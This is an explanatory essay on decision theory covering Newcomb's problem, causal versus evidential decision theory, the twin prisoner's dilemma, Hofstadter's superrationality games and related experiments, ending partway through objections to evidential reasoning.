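# How an agent should act when its decisions are correlated with those of other agents

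## Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma between twins, 1969 to 1981

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what each option will lead to. In most textbook problems, the agent is uncertain about something like tomorrow's weather, which has no connection with how the agent thinks. But two people who face the same choice and reason about it in much the same way will probably reach the same answer, so each person's decision is evidence about the other's even if they never communicate. Two decisions are correlated in this sense when learning about one changes the probability an observer should assign to the other, whether or not either causes the other.

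Philosophers have argued since 1969 about whether an agent should count that kind of evidence when it chooses. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose expected outcome is best when the act itself is counted as evidence. The two theories nearly always lead to the same choice in everyday cases, because an act is mostly evidence of what it causes. They lead to different choices when an act is a sign of something good that it does not cause.

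### Expected utility and dominance

Both theories use expected utility. An outcome's utility is a number representing how much the agent values it, and an act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student who dislikes studying and wants to pass an exam. She assigns a utility of 5 to passing without studying, 1 to passing after studying, −2 to failing without studying and −8 to failing after studying. She thinks she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't. Studying therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

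Dominance reasoning leads to the opposite answer, but it plainly fails in the student's case because studying affects whether she passes. One option dominates another if it is better in every possible state of the world. Not studying is better for her if she is going to pass (5 against 1) and if she is going to fail (−2 against −8), so it dominates studying. This kind of reasoning is attractive because it needs no probabilities.

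The repair is to allow dominance reasoning only where the states are independent of the acts, but "independent" has two readings. Under CDT, the states must be causally independent of the acts, meaning that the act has no influence on them. Under EDT, they must be probabilistically independent, meaning that learning of the act doesn't change their probability.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma each of two people either cooperates, which benefits the other at a cost to oneself, or defects, which is to decline to do so. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working at the RAND Corporation, tried such a game on two colleagues in early 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about two suspects in separate cells, each of whom can go free by confessing against a silent partner. New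 World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma* uses a common set of payoffs, which for the player choosing the row are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Any numbers will do as long as T (defecting against a cooperator) is the highest payoff, followed by R (mutual cooperation), P (mutual defection) and S (cooperating against a defector). Defection dominates because it yields 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. Both players can see this, so they defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating. The game is one-shot, so neither player can retaliate later or earn a reputation. Repeated play makes both possible, which gives the players ordinary causal reasons to cooperate.

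For two strangers who know nothing about each other, CDT and EDT both lead to defection. The situation is different when a player knows that the other is like them. The easiest way to understand that case is to start with Newcomb's problem, which has no second player, or none with anything at stake.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in a 1969 essay, as Schmidtz and Wright recount in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008). An agent may take both of two boxes or only the second. The first holds a thousand dollars, and the second holds either a million dollars or nothing. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices has already predicted this one. If it predicted that the agent would take only the second box, it put the million in. It left that box empty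 if it predicted that the agent would take both or would leave the choice to a random event such as a coin toss. The agent knows all this, and the contents of the boxes can no longer change.

| | Million in the second box | Second box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the second box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Taking both boxes dominates because it brings a thousand dollars more whether or not the opaque box contains the million. Yet almost everyone who takes both gets a thousand dollars, while almost everyone who takes only the opaque box gets a million.

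The EDT formula weights each outcome by the probability of the state given the act:

V(A) = P(S₁ | A) · u(A & S₁) + P(S₂ | A) · u(A & S₂) + …

EDT calculates the value of an act A by multiplying the probability of each state, given that the agent performs A, by the utility of performing A in that state, and adding up the products. Suppose that the agent is 95% confident that the prediction is correct, whichever way she chooses, and that her utility is proportional to money. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the value of taking one box as 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000 and the value of taking both as 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000, so an EDT agent takes one box.

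CDT has several formulations. Robert Stalnaker proposed the first in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978. The version that Lewis published in 1981, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives it, is:

U(A) = P(K₁) · u(A & K₁) + P(K₂) · u(A & K₂) + …

Each K is a complete hypothesis about whether and how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now. The only difference is that the probabilities of these hypotheses are the same for every act. Newcomb's problem has in effect two such hypotheses, that the million is in the box whatever she does and that it is absent whatever she does. Let q be her probability for the first. Taking one box is then worth 1,000,000q, and taking both is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000. Taking both is worth 1,000 more whatever q is, so a CDT agent takes both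 boxes.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, express the contrast in the notation of causal modelling. An EDT agent computes E(U | D = d), the utility to expect on learning that its decision D is d. A CDT agent computes E(U | do(D = d)), the utility to expect if an outside intervention set the decision to d. Such an intervention breaks the link between the decision and the disposition behind it, on which the predictor based its prediction.

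People tend to find one answer or the other obvious. Nozick reviewed readers' letters for Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a 1974 column in *Scientific American*. Of the first 148 correspondents who tried to resolve the puzzle, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Most of the rest rejected the set-up as impossible or contradictory, and five proposed to cheat. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, by contrast, 39% chose both boxes and 31% chose one.

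The case for taking one box rests mostly on the track record. The agent wants money, one-boxers get a million, and she can be one of them. Two-boxers answer that one-boxers are richer because the million was already in the box when they chose. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares one-boxers to business-class passengers, who are richer than people in economy but didn't become rich by flying business. It also gives what is perhaps the best argument for taking both boxes. Suppose a friend has seen inside the second box and wants the agent to do well. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether or not the million is there. The agent knows this in advance, so she can follow the advice without hearing it.

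Many of the letter-writers denied that dominance applies, because the probability that the million is there depends on the act. If one instead divides the possibilities into "the being predicts correctly" and "the being predicts incorrectly", which may well be independent of the act, neither option dominates. Nozick had tried this argument in his original essay but gave it up because it leads to choices that strike nearly everyone as absurd in other cases, such as one in which a gene produces both a scholarly temperament and a fatal disease. He concluded that dominance reasoning can apply even when the probability of a state depends on the act, as long as the act has no influence on the state. Lewis's *Causal decision theory* (1981) more bluntly describes the non-causal theory as commending "an irrational policy" of managing the news in Newcomb problems.

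### Lewis's argument that the two puzzles are one

*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) argues that every prisoner's dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Lewis thought prisoner's dilemmas were very common, so on this view the problem arises often, even though the original version, with a being that predicts choices and gives away millions, is easy to dismiss as science fiction.

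The first step of the argument is to restate the dilemma with Newcomb's sums. Two separated prisoners may each take a thousand dollars or leave it, and a prisoner who leaves it causes the other to receive a million. Each prisoner's situation has three features. First, he is offered a thousand. Second, he may also get a million, but nothing he does now affects whether he will. Third, he gets the million if and only if the other prisoner leaves his thousand. Newcomb's problem shares the first two features and differs only in the third, because the million depends instead on a prediction that the agent will leave the thousand.

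Lewis then argues that the prediction needn't come before the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it. Nobody even needs to make a prediction. It is enough that the million depends on the outcome of some process, and that this outcome could warrant a prediction. The clearest example is simulation, which means building a replica of the agent and putting it in a replica of the predicament to see what it does. The replica might be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or even beads on an abacus. The most readily available replica of a person, though usually a poor one, is another person in the same predicament. If the fellow prisoner serves as the replica, the third feature of Newcomb's problem becomes the third feature of the dilemma.

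A poor replica will do because it only has to be slightly more reliable than chance. Lewis measures reliability as the average of the agent's degree of belief that the process will match her choice if she takes the thousand and her degree of belief that it will match if she leaves it. If r is the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger, the evidential calculation favours leaving the thousand when that average exceeds (1 + r)/2. For prizes of a thousand and a million, the threshold is 0.5005.

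So anyone who takes one box because that choice is evidence that it contains the million should, by the same reasoning, cooperate with a sufficiently similar partner, and anyone who takes both boxes should defect. Lewis took both boxes and would defect however alike the two prisoners were, because defecting leaves each prisoner a thousand better off whatever the other does.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez as arguing that Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma differ significantly. Bermúdez argues that the surer a prisoner is that his partner will match him, the less he regards the mismatched outcomes as possible, and without those outcomes he is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma as he sees it. This objection has some force when the partner is a perfect replica, but much less when the partner is ordinary and imperfect, because causal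 and evidential decision theory recommend different choices even when a mismatch is almost as likely as a match.

### How much correlation is enough

Lewis's prizes are so lopsided that almost any resemblance will do. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 the bar is much higher. A twin prisoner's dilemma is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against an exact or near copy of oneself. Let p be the player's probability that the twin will choose as she does, whichever way she chooses. Under EDT:

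- Cooperating is worth 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p.
- Defecting is worth 1p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p.

Cooperation has the higher expected payoff when 3p > 5 − 4p, or p > 5/7 (about 71%). In any such game, p must exceed (T − S) / [(T − S) + (R − P)]. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a version with prison sentences. A prisoner who confesses gets five years if the partner also confesses and none if the partner stays silent. A prisoner who stays silent gets eight years if the partner confesses and one if the partner also stays silent. The threshold in this version is 2/3. A prisoner who is 80% confident that the partner will make the same choice expects 2.4 years from silence and 4 from confession, so an EDT agent stays silent.

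Under CDT the value of p makes no difference. If the player thinks the twin will cooperate with probability q, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 4q, which is larger by 1 + q. A CDT agent therefore defects even against a perfect copy. She is certain that both will get 1, but she defects because, given that the twin will defect, she would get less by cooperating.

A simpler form of the dilemma brings out what is doing the work. Suppose that cooperating costs the player c and gives the other player b, with b larger than c, and that the other faces the same offer. This is the donation form, and Lewis's game is an instance of it, with c a thousand and b a million. Under EDT, cooperating is worth b · P(other cooperates | I cooperate) − c, and defecting is worth b · P(other cooperates | I defect). Call the difference between these two probabilities the evidential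 gap: the probability that another cooperates given that I do, minus the probability that the other cooperates given that I defect. Cooperation then has the higher expected value when

b × gap > c, or equivalently b > c / gap.

If the probability of a match is p whatever the player chooses, the gap is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. An 80% match rate gives a gap of 0.6, so the benefit to the other player must exceed the cost divided by 0.6, which is 5/3 of the cost.

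| Match rate | Evidential gap | Benefit must exceed the cost by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 50.05% | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 5 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 1.67 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 1.11 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

The first row is Lewis's threshold again. (The game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 isn't quite of this form. Defecting there gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, so the cost of cooperating varies with what the other does.)

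The gap can be small even when the other player is very likely to cooperate. Suppose a player thinks that the other will cooperate with probability 95% if she cooperates and 80% if she defects. The gap is only 0.15, so under EDT the benefit must be nearly seven times the cost for her to cooperate. If she thinks that the other will cooperate with probability 95% whatever she does, the gap is zero, and EDT and CDT both tell her to defect.

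### Whose probabilities?

The probabilities in these formulas are credences, the agent's own degrees of belief. Lewis speaks of the reliability of the predictive process as the agent estimates it. The frequency with which past players matched one another may inform those credences, but it can mislead badly. Suppose 89% of people in a population cooperate, each choosing independently. Random pairs will match about 80% of the time (0.89² + 0.11² ≈ 0.80). Someone who put that figure into the formula would get a gap of 0.6, but the correct gap, for anyone who knows that people choose independently, is zero.

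Conversely, events can be correlated in an agent's credences even when they are physically independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. One toss doesn't influence the next, but heads on the first toss is evidence that the coin favours heads, and so evidence about the second. For an observer who knows the exact bias, the first toss is no longer evidence about the second, though the coin and its frequencies are the same. Similarly, two players in the same game can have different evidential gaps because one knows more about the other.

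The economist William Bamberger, one of Gardner's correspondents, also thought that one-boxers went wrong here. He wrote that they compare the average winnings of people who take one box with those of people who take two, when they should compare what a given individual would get from each choice. Nozick agreed that the focus should be on the individual, but noted that this left open the hard question of how an individual should arrive at the probabilities for her own case.

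### Where the correlation comes from

An agent might expect another to decide as she does for at least three reasons, and the gap behaves differently in each.

The first is copying. MacDermott and colleagues describe a player who can see that her opponent runs source code identical to her own. She knows that the code yields the same policy for both, but she can find out what that policy is only by deciding. Here the gap is close to 1 even if the code is bad, because copies of a bad program still match. Lewis notes, however, that if two agents are alike in tending to choose at random, neither's choice is good evidence about the other's. People almost never meet exact copies of themselves, but an AI system's code or weights can be duplicated, which is why MacDermott and colleagues think the question bears on AI in particular.

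The second source of correlation is a shared cause. In Nozick's own twin case, two brothers carry a gene that inclines both towards the same move. A common upbringing or training could have the same effect. Copying is strictly a special case, since identical code is a common cause of what both programs do, but a gene or an upbringing usually determines much less of the decision. If a brother can already feel which way he is inclined, that knowledge may screen off his choice, so that the choice gives him no further evidence about his twin's. Much of the later defence of EDT depends on how often this happens.

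Two prisoners with no common history may also decide alike because they apply the same standards of reasoning, just as two strangers who add up the same column of figures will get the same total. Lawrence Davis argued in 1977 that two rational partners are alike because both are rational. Lewis cites him and adds that a shared kind of irrationality would work as well. But shared standards make partners choose alike only if the standards settle the question. If competent philosophers split 39 to 31 over Newcomb's problem, one can infer rather little about a partner's choice from knowing that she reasons competently. Douglas Hofstadter, who in 1983 rested his whole case for cooperation on shared standards, supposed that ideal reasoners would not split.

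## Superrationality and how people choose in experiments, from 1983

If ideal reasoners all make the same choice, each can find out what the others will do by working out what to do herself. Hofstadter, an AI researcher, made this argument in two 1983 *Scientific American* columns, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). He disliked the standard analysis of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma because two intelligent people who follow it both get less than they could have. He wrote to twenty friends and offered them real money to play.

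### Hofstadter's letter and his argument

Each friend had to telephone with a single letter, C for cooperate or D for defect, and a short reason. The choice counted as that friend's move against each of the nineteen others, with payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0. If all cooperated, they would get $57 each (19 × 3), and if all defected, $19 each. A lone defector would get $95 and leave the others with $54 each. Hofstadter told the players to get as much money as they could for themselves, without caring who got the most, and forbade them to consult anyone. In a postscript he asked whether they would change their answers if they imagined that all the others had sent in theirs a week earlier.

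His own answer was that everyone should cooperate, for these reasons:

1. Every player decides by reasoning alone and knows that the others do the same.
2. If reasoning settles the question, it settles it the same way for everyone. Two schoolchildren at opposite ends of the country both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13.
3. So either all the players will cooperate or all will defect.
4. Each player gets $57 in the first case and $19 in the second.
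5. Each player prefers $57, so reasoning favours cooperation, and all will cooperate.

Superrationality is the principle that agents who know they reason alike should choose what is best if all of them choose it. Hofstadter added that each player must be rational and also rely on the others to be rational, rely on them to rely on everyone else, and so on. Oesterheld points out in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) that Lawrence Davis had discussed the basic argument in 1977 and Terence Horgan in 1981, before Hofstadter gave it this name.

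To many people, "if I choose C, everyone will" sounds like a belief in telepathy. Hofstadter replied with a variation on the division problem. Suppose a pile of envelopes on a desk holds other people's answers to 507 ÷ 13. Someone writes down 49, checks her work and changes it to 39. She now expects the others to have written 39 too, but she doesn't think her correction changed their answers. In the same way, a player who switches from D to C after further thought should revise her opinion of what the others wrote, even if they wrote it last week.

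### What the twenty friends did

Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15.

Most of the defectors whose reasons Hofstadter quotes relied on dominance. David Policansky compared the choice to pressing one of two buttons, knowing only that the second pays more. Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the choice and wanted to cooperate, but reasoned that he might as well treat the others' choices as fixed, since nothing he did would affect them. Robert Axelrod, known for showing how well cooperative strategies do in repeated dilemmas, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round. Martin Gardner found the problem as bad as Newcomb's and defected with regret.

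The cooperators didn't give Hofstadter's argument either. Chris Morgan flipped a coin. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the one who sold it, and Charles Brenner didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector. A player could cooperate on any of these grounds without believing that the choices were correlated.

One player, Scott Buresh, noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time. He assumed that he was typical and inferred that six or seven players would cooperate, and six did. Against that many cooperators he would earn about three times as much by defecting, so he defected. Buresh treated his inclination, but not his final decision, as evidence about the others. Hofstadter objected that other cool-headed people would make the same calculation and that Buresh should have allowed for this.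 An evidential decision theorist would instead ask whether the decision gave Buresh any more evidence about the others once he knew his inclination. If it didn't, he was right to defect even by the evidential formula.

The replies are poor evidence about whether people find superrationality convincing. Hofstadter told the players in his letter that they were all very bright, and about equally so, but not that everyone would decide by reasoning alone. He later wished he had included a paragraph saying this. Without it, an EDT agent could reasonably have defected too. With these payoffs, if a player expects 30% of the others to cooperate if she defects, cooperating has a higher expected payoff only if she expects more than 73% of them to cooperate if she does. Few people think a letter to twenty friends creates a correlation that strong.

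### Common rationality and similarity

The argument also has a gap. If there is one rational answer and all the players are rational, only one of the two cases in step 3 can occur, but step 4 compares them as though both could. Suppose defection is the rational choice because it dominates. Then rational players all defect, and they could all cooperate only if they stopped being rational. Treating mutual cooperation as something rational players might reach therefore assumes that cooperating might be rational, which is what Hofstadter set out to prove. The game theorist Ken Binmore has pressed this objection for decades and calls the mistake the fallacy of the twins.

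Two players' decisions can be connected even if the players don't know each other to be rational. Oesterheld distinguishes two versions of the letter. In one, the game master tells the players that they are all highly rational. In the other, he tells them only that they think in similar ways about odd problems like this one. The second version requires no assumption about which answer is rational, or even that the players reason well, because a player can expect another to make the same mistake she does. Her decision is then evidence about the other's in the ordinary sense, as one thermometer's reading is evidence of what another of the same make will show.

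Oesterheld prefers the argument from similarity, partly because there is seldom an authority to certify that everyone is rational. This argument isn't open to the charge of circularity, but it doesn't derive cooperation from rationality alone, as Hofstadter claimed to do. It gives an agent a reason to cooperate only if she already accepts that she should count her own choice as evidence. Lewis didn't accept this, even though he granted that the prisoners might be exactly alike. Similarity also comes in degrees, and Oesterheld concedes that even after receiving such a letter he wouldn't think of his decision as determining the others' with near certainty.

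### The twenty-player donation game

Oesterheld replaces Hofstadter's payoffs with simpler ones. Each of twenty players may cooperate, which gives every other player $2, or defect, which gives the defector $5.

| What happens | What the player gets |
|---|---|
| All twenty cooperate | $38 |
| All twenty defect | $5 |
| The player alone defects | $43 |
| The player alone cooperates | $0 |

Defection dominates because it adds $5 whatever the others do. Under EDT, a player also considers how many more of the nineteen others she should expect to cooperate if she does. Each one is worth $2 to her, so cooperation has the higher expected payoff if the evidential gap multiplied by 38 exceeds 5, and a gap of 0.14 is enough. In Hofstadter's original game, the number of players doesn't affect the threshold because everyone plays a separate dilemma against everyone else. Here, a single sacrifice of $5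 benefits all the others at once, so the required gap shrinks as the group grows. With only two or three players, even perfect copies would each earn more by defecting.

A player's knowledge about the others matters as much as her similarity to them. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who has spent years betting on the replies to such letters and become almost perfect at predicting them. He hands a player back her postcard, marked C, and tells her that eighteen of the nineteen others will defect. She can now learn hardly anything about their choices from her own, so she loses the evidential reason to cooperate. She would also lose it if he told her that all the others would cooperate. If he does this with every player, they will all defect and end up poorer than if he had kept quiet, although each would have welcomed the information.

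Correlation can also spread doubt, as in a game that Hofstadter credits to his friend Bob Wolf, a mathematician. Twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000. If anyone does, those who pushed get $100 each and the rest get nothing. A player who is sure that the others will hold back does best by holding back too, so she has no temptation to exploit them. But a player who hesitates slightly may realize that the others are probably hesitating too, and that they have also noticed this. If the others decide independently, she needs to be about 89% sure that each of them will hold back before holding back has the higher expected payoff. Hofstadter calls the process by which slight hesitation leads to widespread pushing "reverberant doubt", and suspects that quick thinkers are more prone to it than slow ones. Wolf himself would have pushed,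 even in a group of logicians.

### Why superrational players may roll dice

In some games, everyone does badly if they all do the same thing. Hofstadter opened his June column with one he called the Platonia dilemma. An oil trillionaire writes to twenty leading rational thinkers and offers a billion dollars to whoever sends a telegram within 48 hours. If two or more reply, nobody gets anything. The players don't know who the others are and aren't allowed to share the prize.

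A player who sends no telegram can't win, so the usual reasoning leads all twenty to send one, and they get nothing. If they all hold back, they also get nothing. Superrational players therefore need a common policy that lets them act differently, and they can have one if each sends a telegram with the same probability p. With n players, the chance that a particular player wins is

p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹,

because she must send a telegram and the n − 1 others must not. Tohmé and Viglizzo (2018), in *Superrational types*, find the best p by setting the derivative to zero. This gives 1 − p = (n − 1)p, and so p = 1/n. Each of the twenty should roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram if one chosen face comes up. The chance that exactly one does so is about 38%, which gives each player a little under a 2% chance of the billion. The rolls have to be independent, of course. Exact copies whose dice always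 landed alike would be no better off than before.

A player who loses the die roll may wonder why she shouldn't send the telegram anyway, since she can't win otherwise. Hofstadter answers that someone who would do this never really decided to abide by the die, because what she does shows what she decided, whatever she told herself beforehand. For people who doubt their willpower, he suggests a button that rolls the die and acts on the result at once.

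The policy that would be best if everyone followed it is sometimes to randomize rather than always cooperate. In the ordinary dilemma, randomizing doesn't help. If both players independently cooperate with probability p, each expects 1 + 3p − p², which is highest at p = 1. But if the temptation payoff is 10 instead of 5, each expects 1 + 8p − 6p², which is highest at p = 2/3. Each player then expects about 3.67, compared with 3 if both always cooperate.

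At the end of the column, Hofstadter invited readers to enter a real lottery. Anyone could submit any number of entries on one postcard, and the prize was a million dollars divided by the total number of entries. He guessed that about 10,000 people had read the column carefully. If each of them had rolled a die with 6,667 faces and sent one entry only if a particular face came up, the expected prize would have been nearly $520,000. He received more than 2,000 postcards. Of these, 1,133 asked for one entry, 33 asked for a million, and 14 asked for a googolplex, a 1 followed by a googol of zeros. Others filled the card with definitions of still larger numbers, and the prize was effectively zero.

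Most of these people had presumably just read the case for superrationality, which makes the result more damaging than the replies to the letter. But the postcards are a biased sample, because almost every reader who took the advice would have rolled a losing face and sent nothing. A few of them wrote to tell Hofstadter, but he couldn't count the rest. A single reader who entered a googolplex times could also ruin the lottery, so a superrational reader who expected even one such entry had no reason to roll the die.

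### Formal versions

Game theorists have since tried to state the principle precisely. Tohmé and Viglizzo consider games in which all the players have the same actions available. Write πᵢ for the payoff to player i. An action a\* is superrationally justifiable if

πᵢ(a\*, …, a\*) ≥ πᵢ(a, …, a) for every player i and every action a.

In words, no player would do better if everyone switched to some other shared action. Such an action always exists in a symmetric game, where the players' positions are interchangeable, because everyone gets the same payoff when everyone acts alike. But it may not be a good one. If two players get 1 each for choosing differently and 0 for choosing the same, every shared action yields 0, and if each tosses a coin to choose, they get only a half each on average. The ordinary solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's action is a best reply to the other's.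 It gives both of them 1 if they can settle who does what.

The other half of *Superrational types* is about what the players would have to believe. In game theory, a player's type summarizes her beliefs, including her beliefs about the others' beliefs. Tohmé and Viglizzo obtain superrational play by restricting the choices a player regards as conceivable, so that she considers only outcomes in which everyone acts alike. This makes Binmore's complaint clear, because the result depends entirely on that restriction, and someone has to justify it.

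The definition also doesn't cover players whose interests differ. Suppose two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers boxing and the other ballet. The first does best if both choose boxing and the second if both choose ballet, so no shared action, random or not, is best for both. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny 2017) extends the idea to asymmetric games by assuming that each player would have correctly predicted the other's choice, whatever it had been. The method eliminates every outcome that gives some player less than she can guarantee herself, then repeats this step with the outcomes that remain.

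In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, each player can guarantee herself 1 by defecting, which rules out the two outcomes in which a cooperator gets 0. With only mutual cooperation and mutual defection left, cooperating guarantees 3, so mutual defection, which gives 1, is ruled out too. In one of Fourny's examples, an asymmetric game with three actions for each player, the Nash equilibrium gives the players 5 and 6, while the elimination leaves an outcome that gives them 6 and 8. At most one outcome survives the elimination, and sometimes none does. When one survives, no other outcome is better for both players, and in symmetric games it agrees with Hofstadter's.

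The economist John Roemer arrived at a similar condition in a different way. In a simple Kantian equilibrium, each player takes the action she would most like everyone to take. Where people contribute different amounts to a common project, Roemer's condition is that nobody would want all the contributions to rise or fall by the same proportion. Roemer intends these conditions to describe how cooperative people think. They don't depend on whether one person's choice is evidence about another's, so a Kantian player may cooperate with people quite unlike her, where an EDT agent would defect.

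### Voting

Hofstadter's second column applied the argument to ordinary life. A person defects, in his sense, by driving everywhere, by ignoring a drought because others will save water, or by staying home on election day because one vote can't make a difference. He thought such people fail to see how typical they are. Anyone who reasons this way should expect many others to do the same.

CDT and EDT can disagree about whether to vote. Suppose that a citizen values her party's victory at $1,000, that voting costs her $20 in time and trouble, and that her vote has a one in a million chance of deciding the election. The causal benefit of voting is a tenth of a cent, so a CDT agent stays at home. But people who share her politics and temperament are weighing the same considerations, so her choice is evidence about theirs. If she would be 53% confident of victory after learning that she had voted,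 and 50% confident after learning that she hadn't, the evidential value of voting is $30, and an EDT agent votes.

The three percentage points are hard to justify, though, because supporters of the other party are also deciding whether to vote. If her decision is equally good evidence of turnout on both sides, it is no evidence about who will win. For it to be evidence that her party will win, she would have to resemble her fellow supporters more than her opponents in whatever makes people vote.

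Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, built an experiment around this difference. They asked participants to imagine an election and varied the account of what would decide it. In one version, the result depended on which party's supporters turned out in greater numbers, so a supporter's decision to vote was a sign of how her side would do. In the other, it depended on voters who belonged to neither party, so her decision was no such sign. A single vote had the same causal weight in both. People were more willing to vote in the first version, and Quattrone and Tversky called this the voter's illusion. Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a set of student notes on the paper, objects that this was a survey about a hypothetical election. The objection is fair, since saying that one would vote takes less effort than voting.

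In the paper's other experiment, thirty-eight undergraduates held a forearm in circulating cold water, exercised, and then put the forearm in the water again. Some had learned that tolerating the cold for longer after exercise was a sign of a healthy heart, and others had learned that tolerating it for less time was the healthy sign. The students tended to change their times in the direction that indicated a healthy heart, even though holding an arm in water does nothing for the heart. Here the correlation comes from a shared cause, as in Nozick's case of the gene.

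The students were not necessarily following EDT. A student who deliberately keeps her arm in the water to get a good result learns about her determination, but rather little about her heart. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, argue that people fool themselves in this way when the situation is vague enough for them to treat something they did on purpose as something they only observed. In their four experiments, people did a dot-tracking task. An EDT agent doesn't need such vagueness, because she knows that she is choosing and asks what the choice indicates given everything else she knows, including her motive.

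### Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma in the laboratory

In *Thinking through uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky (1992) compared what people do in a prisoner's dilemma when they know the other player's move and when they don't. Many defected both when they learned that the other player had defected and when they learned that the other player had cooperated, but cooperated when they didn't know. This violates the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. Under that principle, someone who would choose the same act however an uncertainty turned out should also choose it before finding out. Shafir and Tversky concluded that people often fail to think through the branches of a decision one by one.

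An evidential decision theorist can describe the same behaviour as sensible. Once a player knows the other's move, her own choice is no longer evidence about it, and she should defect, as the player at the post office should. While she doesn't know, her choice may be evidence, and if the gap is large enough she should cooperate. The experiment can't show which description is right, because that depends on whether the sure-thing principle applies when acts and states are correlated, which was the original dispute over Newcomb's problem. The participants also may not have been thinking about correlation. Someone who cooperates out of decency, but no longer feels obliged to once she knows what the other player did, would behave in much the same way.

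Shafir and Tversky also gave Newcomb's problem to 40 people. To discourage them from thinking that their choice could change a prediction already made, they replaced the mysterious being with a computer program that based its predictions on a database of earlier choices. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports that 26 people took one box and 14 took both. Shafir and Tversky saw no reason to take one box without backwards causation, and attributed the majority's choice to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence the prediction although they don't believe that they can. In calling it that, they assumed that CDT is correct. In an earlier study, by MacCrimmon and Larson in 1979, 17 of 19 participants took one box, but some of them may have believed in backwards causation.

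*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two newer studies. In the first, a majority took one box. The second did more to exclude backwards causation, and a majority took both. If that is why the result changed, many one-boxers in the older experiments were reasoning causally about a situation they had misunderstood, and their choices don't support EDT. The two-boxers don't fit textbook causal decision theory either. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, but if she forgot her choice, she would be pleased to learn that she had taken one, because she would then almost certainly be rich. The study found no such difference between what ordinary two-boxers chose and what they would like to learn they had chosen.

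The majority's choice in these experiments is a weak guide to rational choice because it changes with the wording of the story. Even a consistent majority would be a weak guide, since people also make systematic mistakes in arithmetic and logic. The results should still affect the probabilities an agent uses. Someone who has read that fourteen of Hofstadter's twenty friends defected already knows something about how people like her behave in that game, so she learns less about their behavior from her own decision.

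## Objections to treating one's own choice as evidence, 1978 to 2014

Laboratory results can't settle whether an agent is right to treat her choice as evidence about other people's, and most decision theorists think she isn't. The most obvious objection is that her choice can't affect the other players' choices, because they have already chosen or are choosing out of her reach. In the twenty-player donation game, a player who writes C gives up $5 without adding a C to any of the other nineteen postcards.

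### Dominance and the argument from wealth

Evidential decision theorists usually reply that agents who follow their theory earn more. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 90% of the time, people who take one box average $900,000 and people who take both average $101,000. Groups of perfect copies who play the donation game get $38 each if they cooperate and $5 each if they defect. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, call this the best-known argument for EDT. The question in their title is a taunt that one-boxers aimed at two-boxers.

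In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells points out that the argument is circular if it starts from the premise that a rational agent maximizes her expected return. Expected return in this sense is evidential expected value, so the premise assumes that EDT is correct. A better version is an inference to the best explanation. EDT agents end up richer on average, and one-boxers say the best explanation is that these agents choose better.

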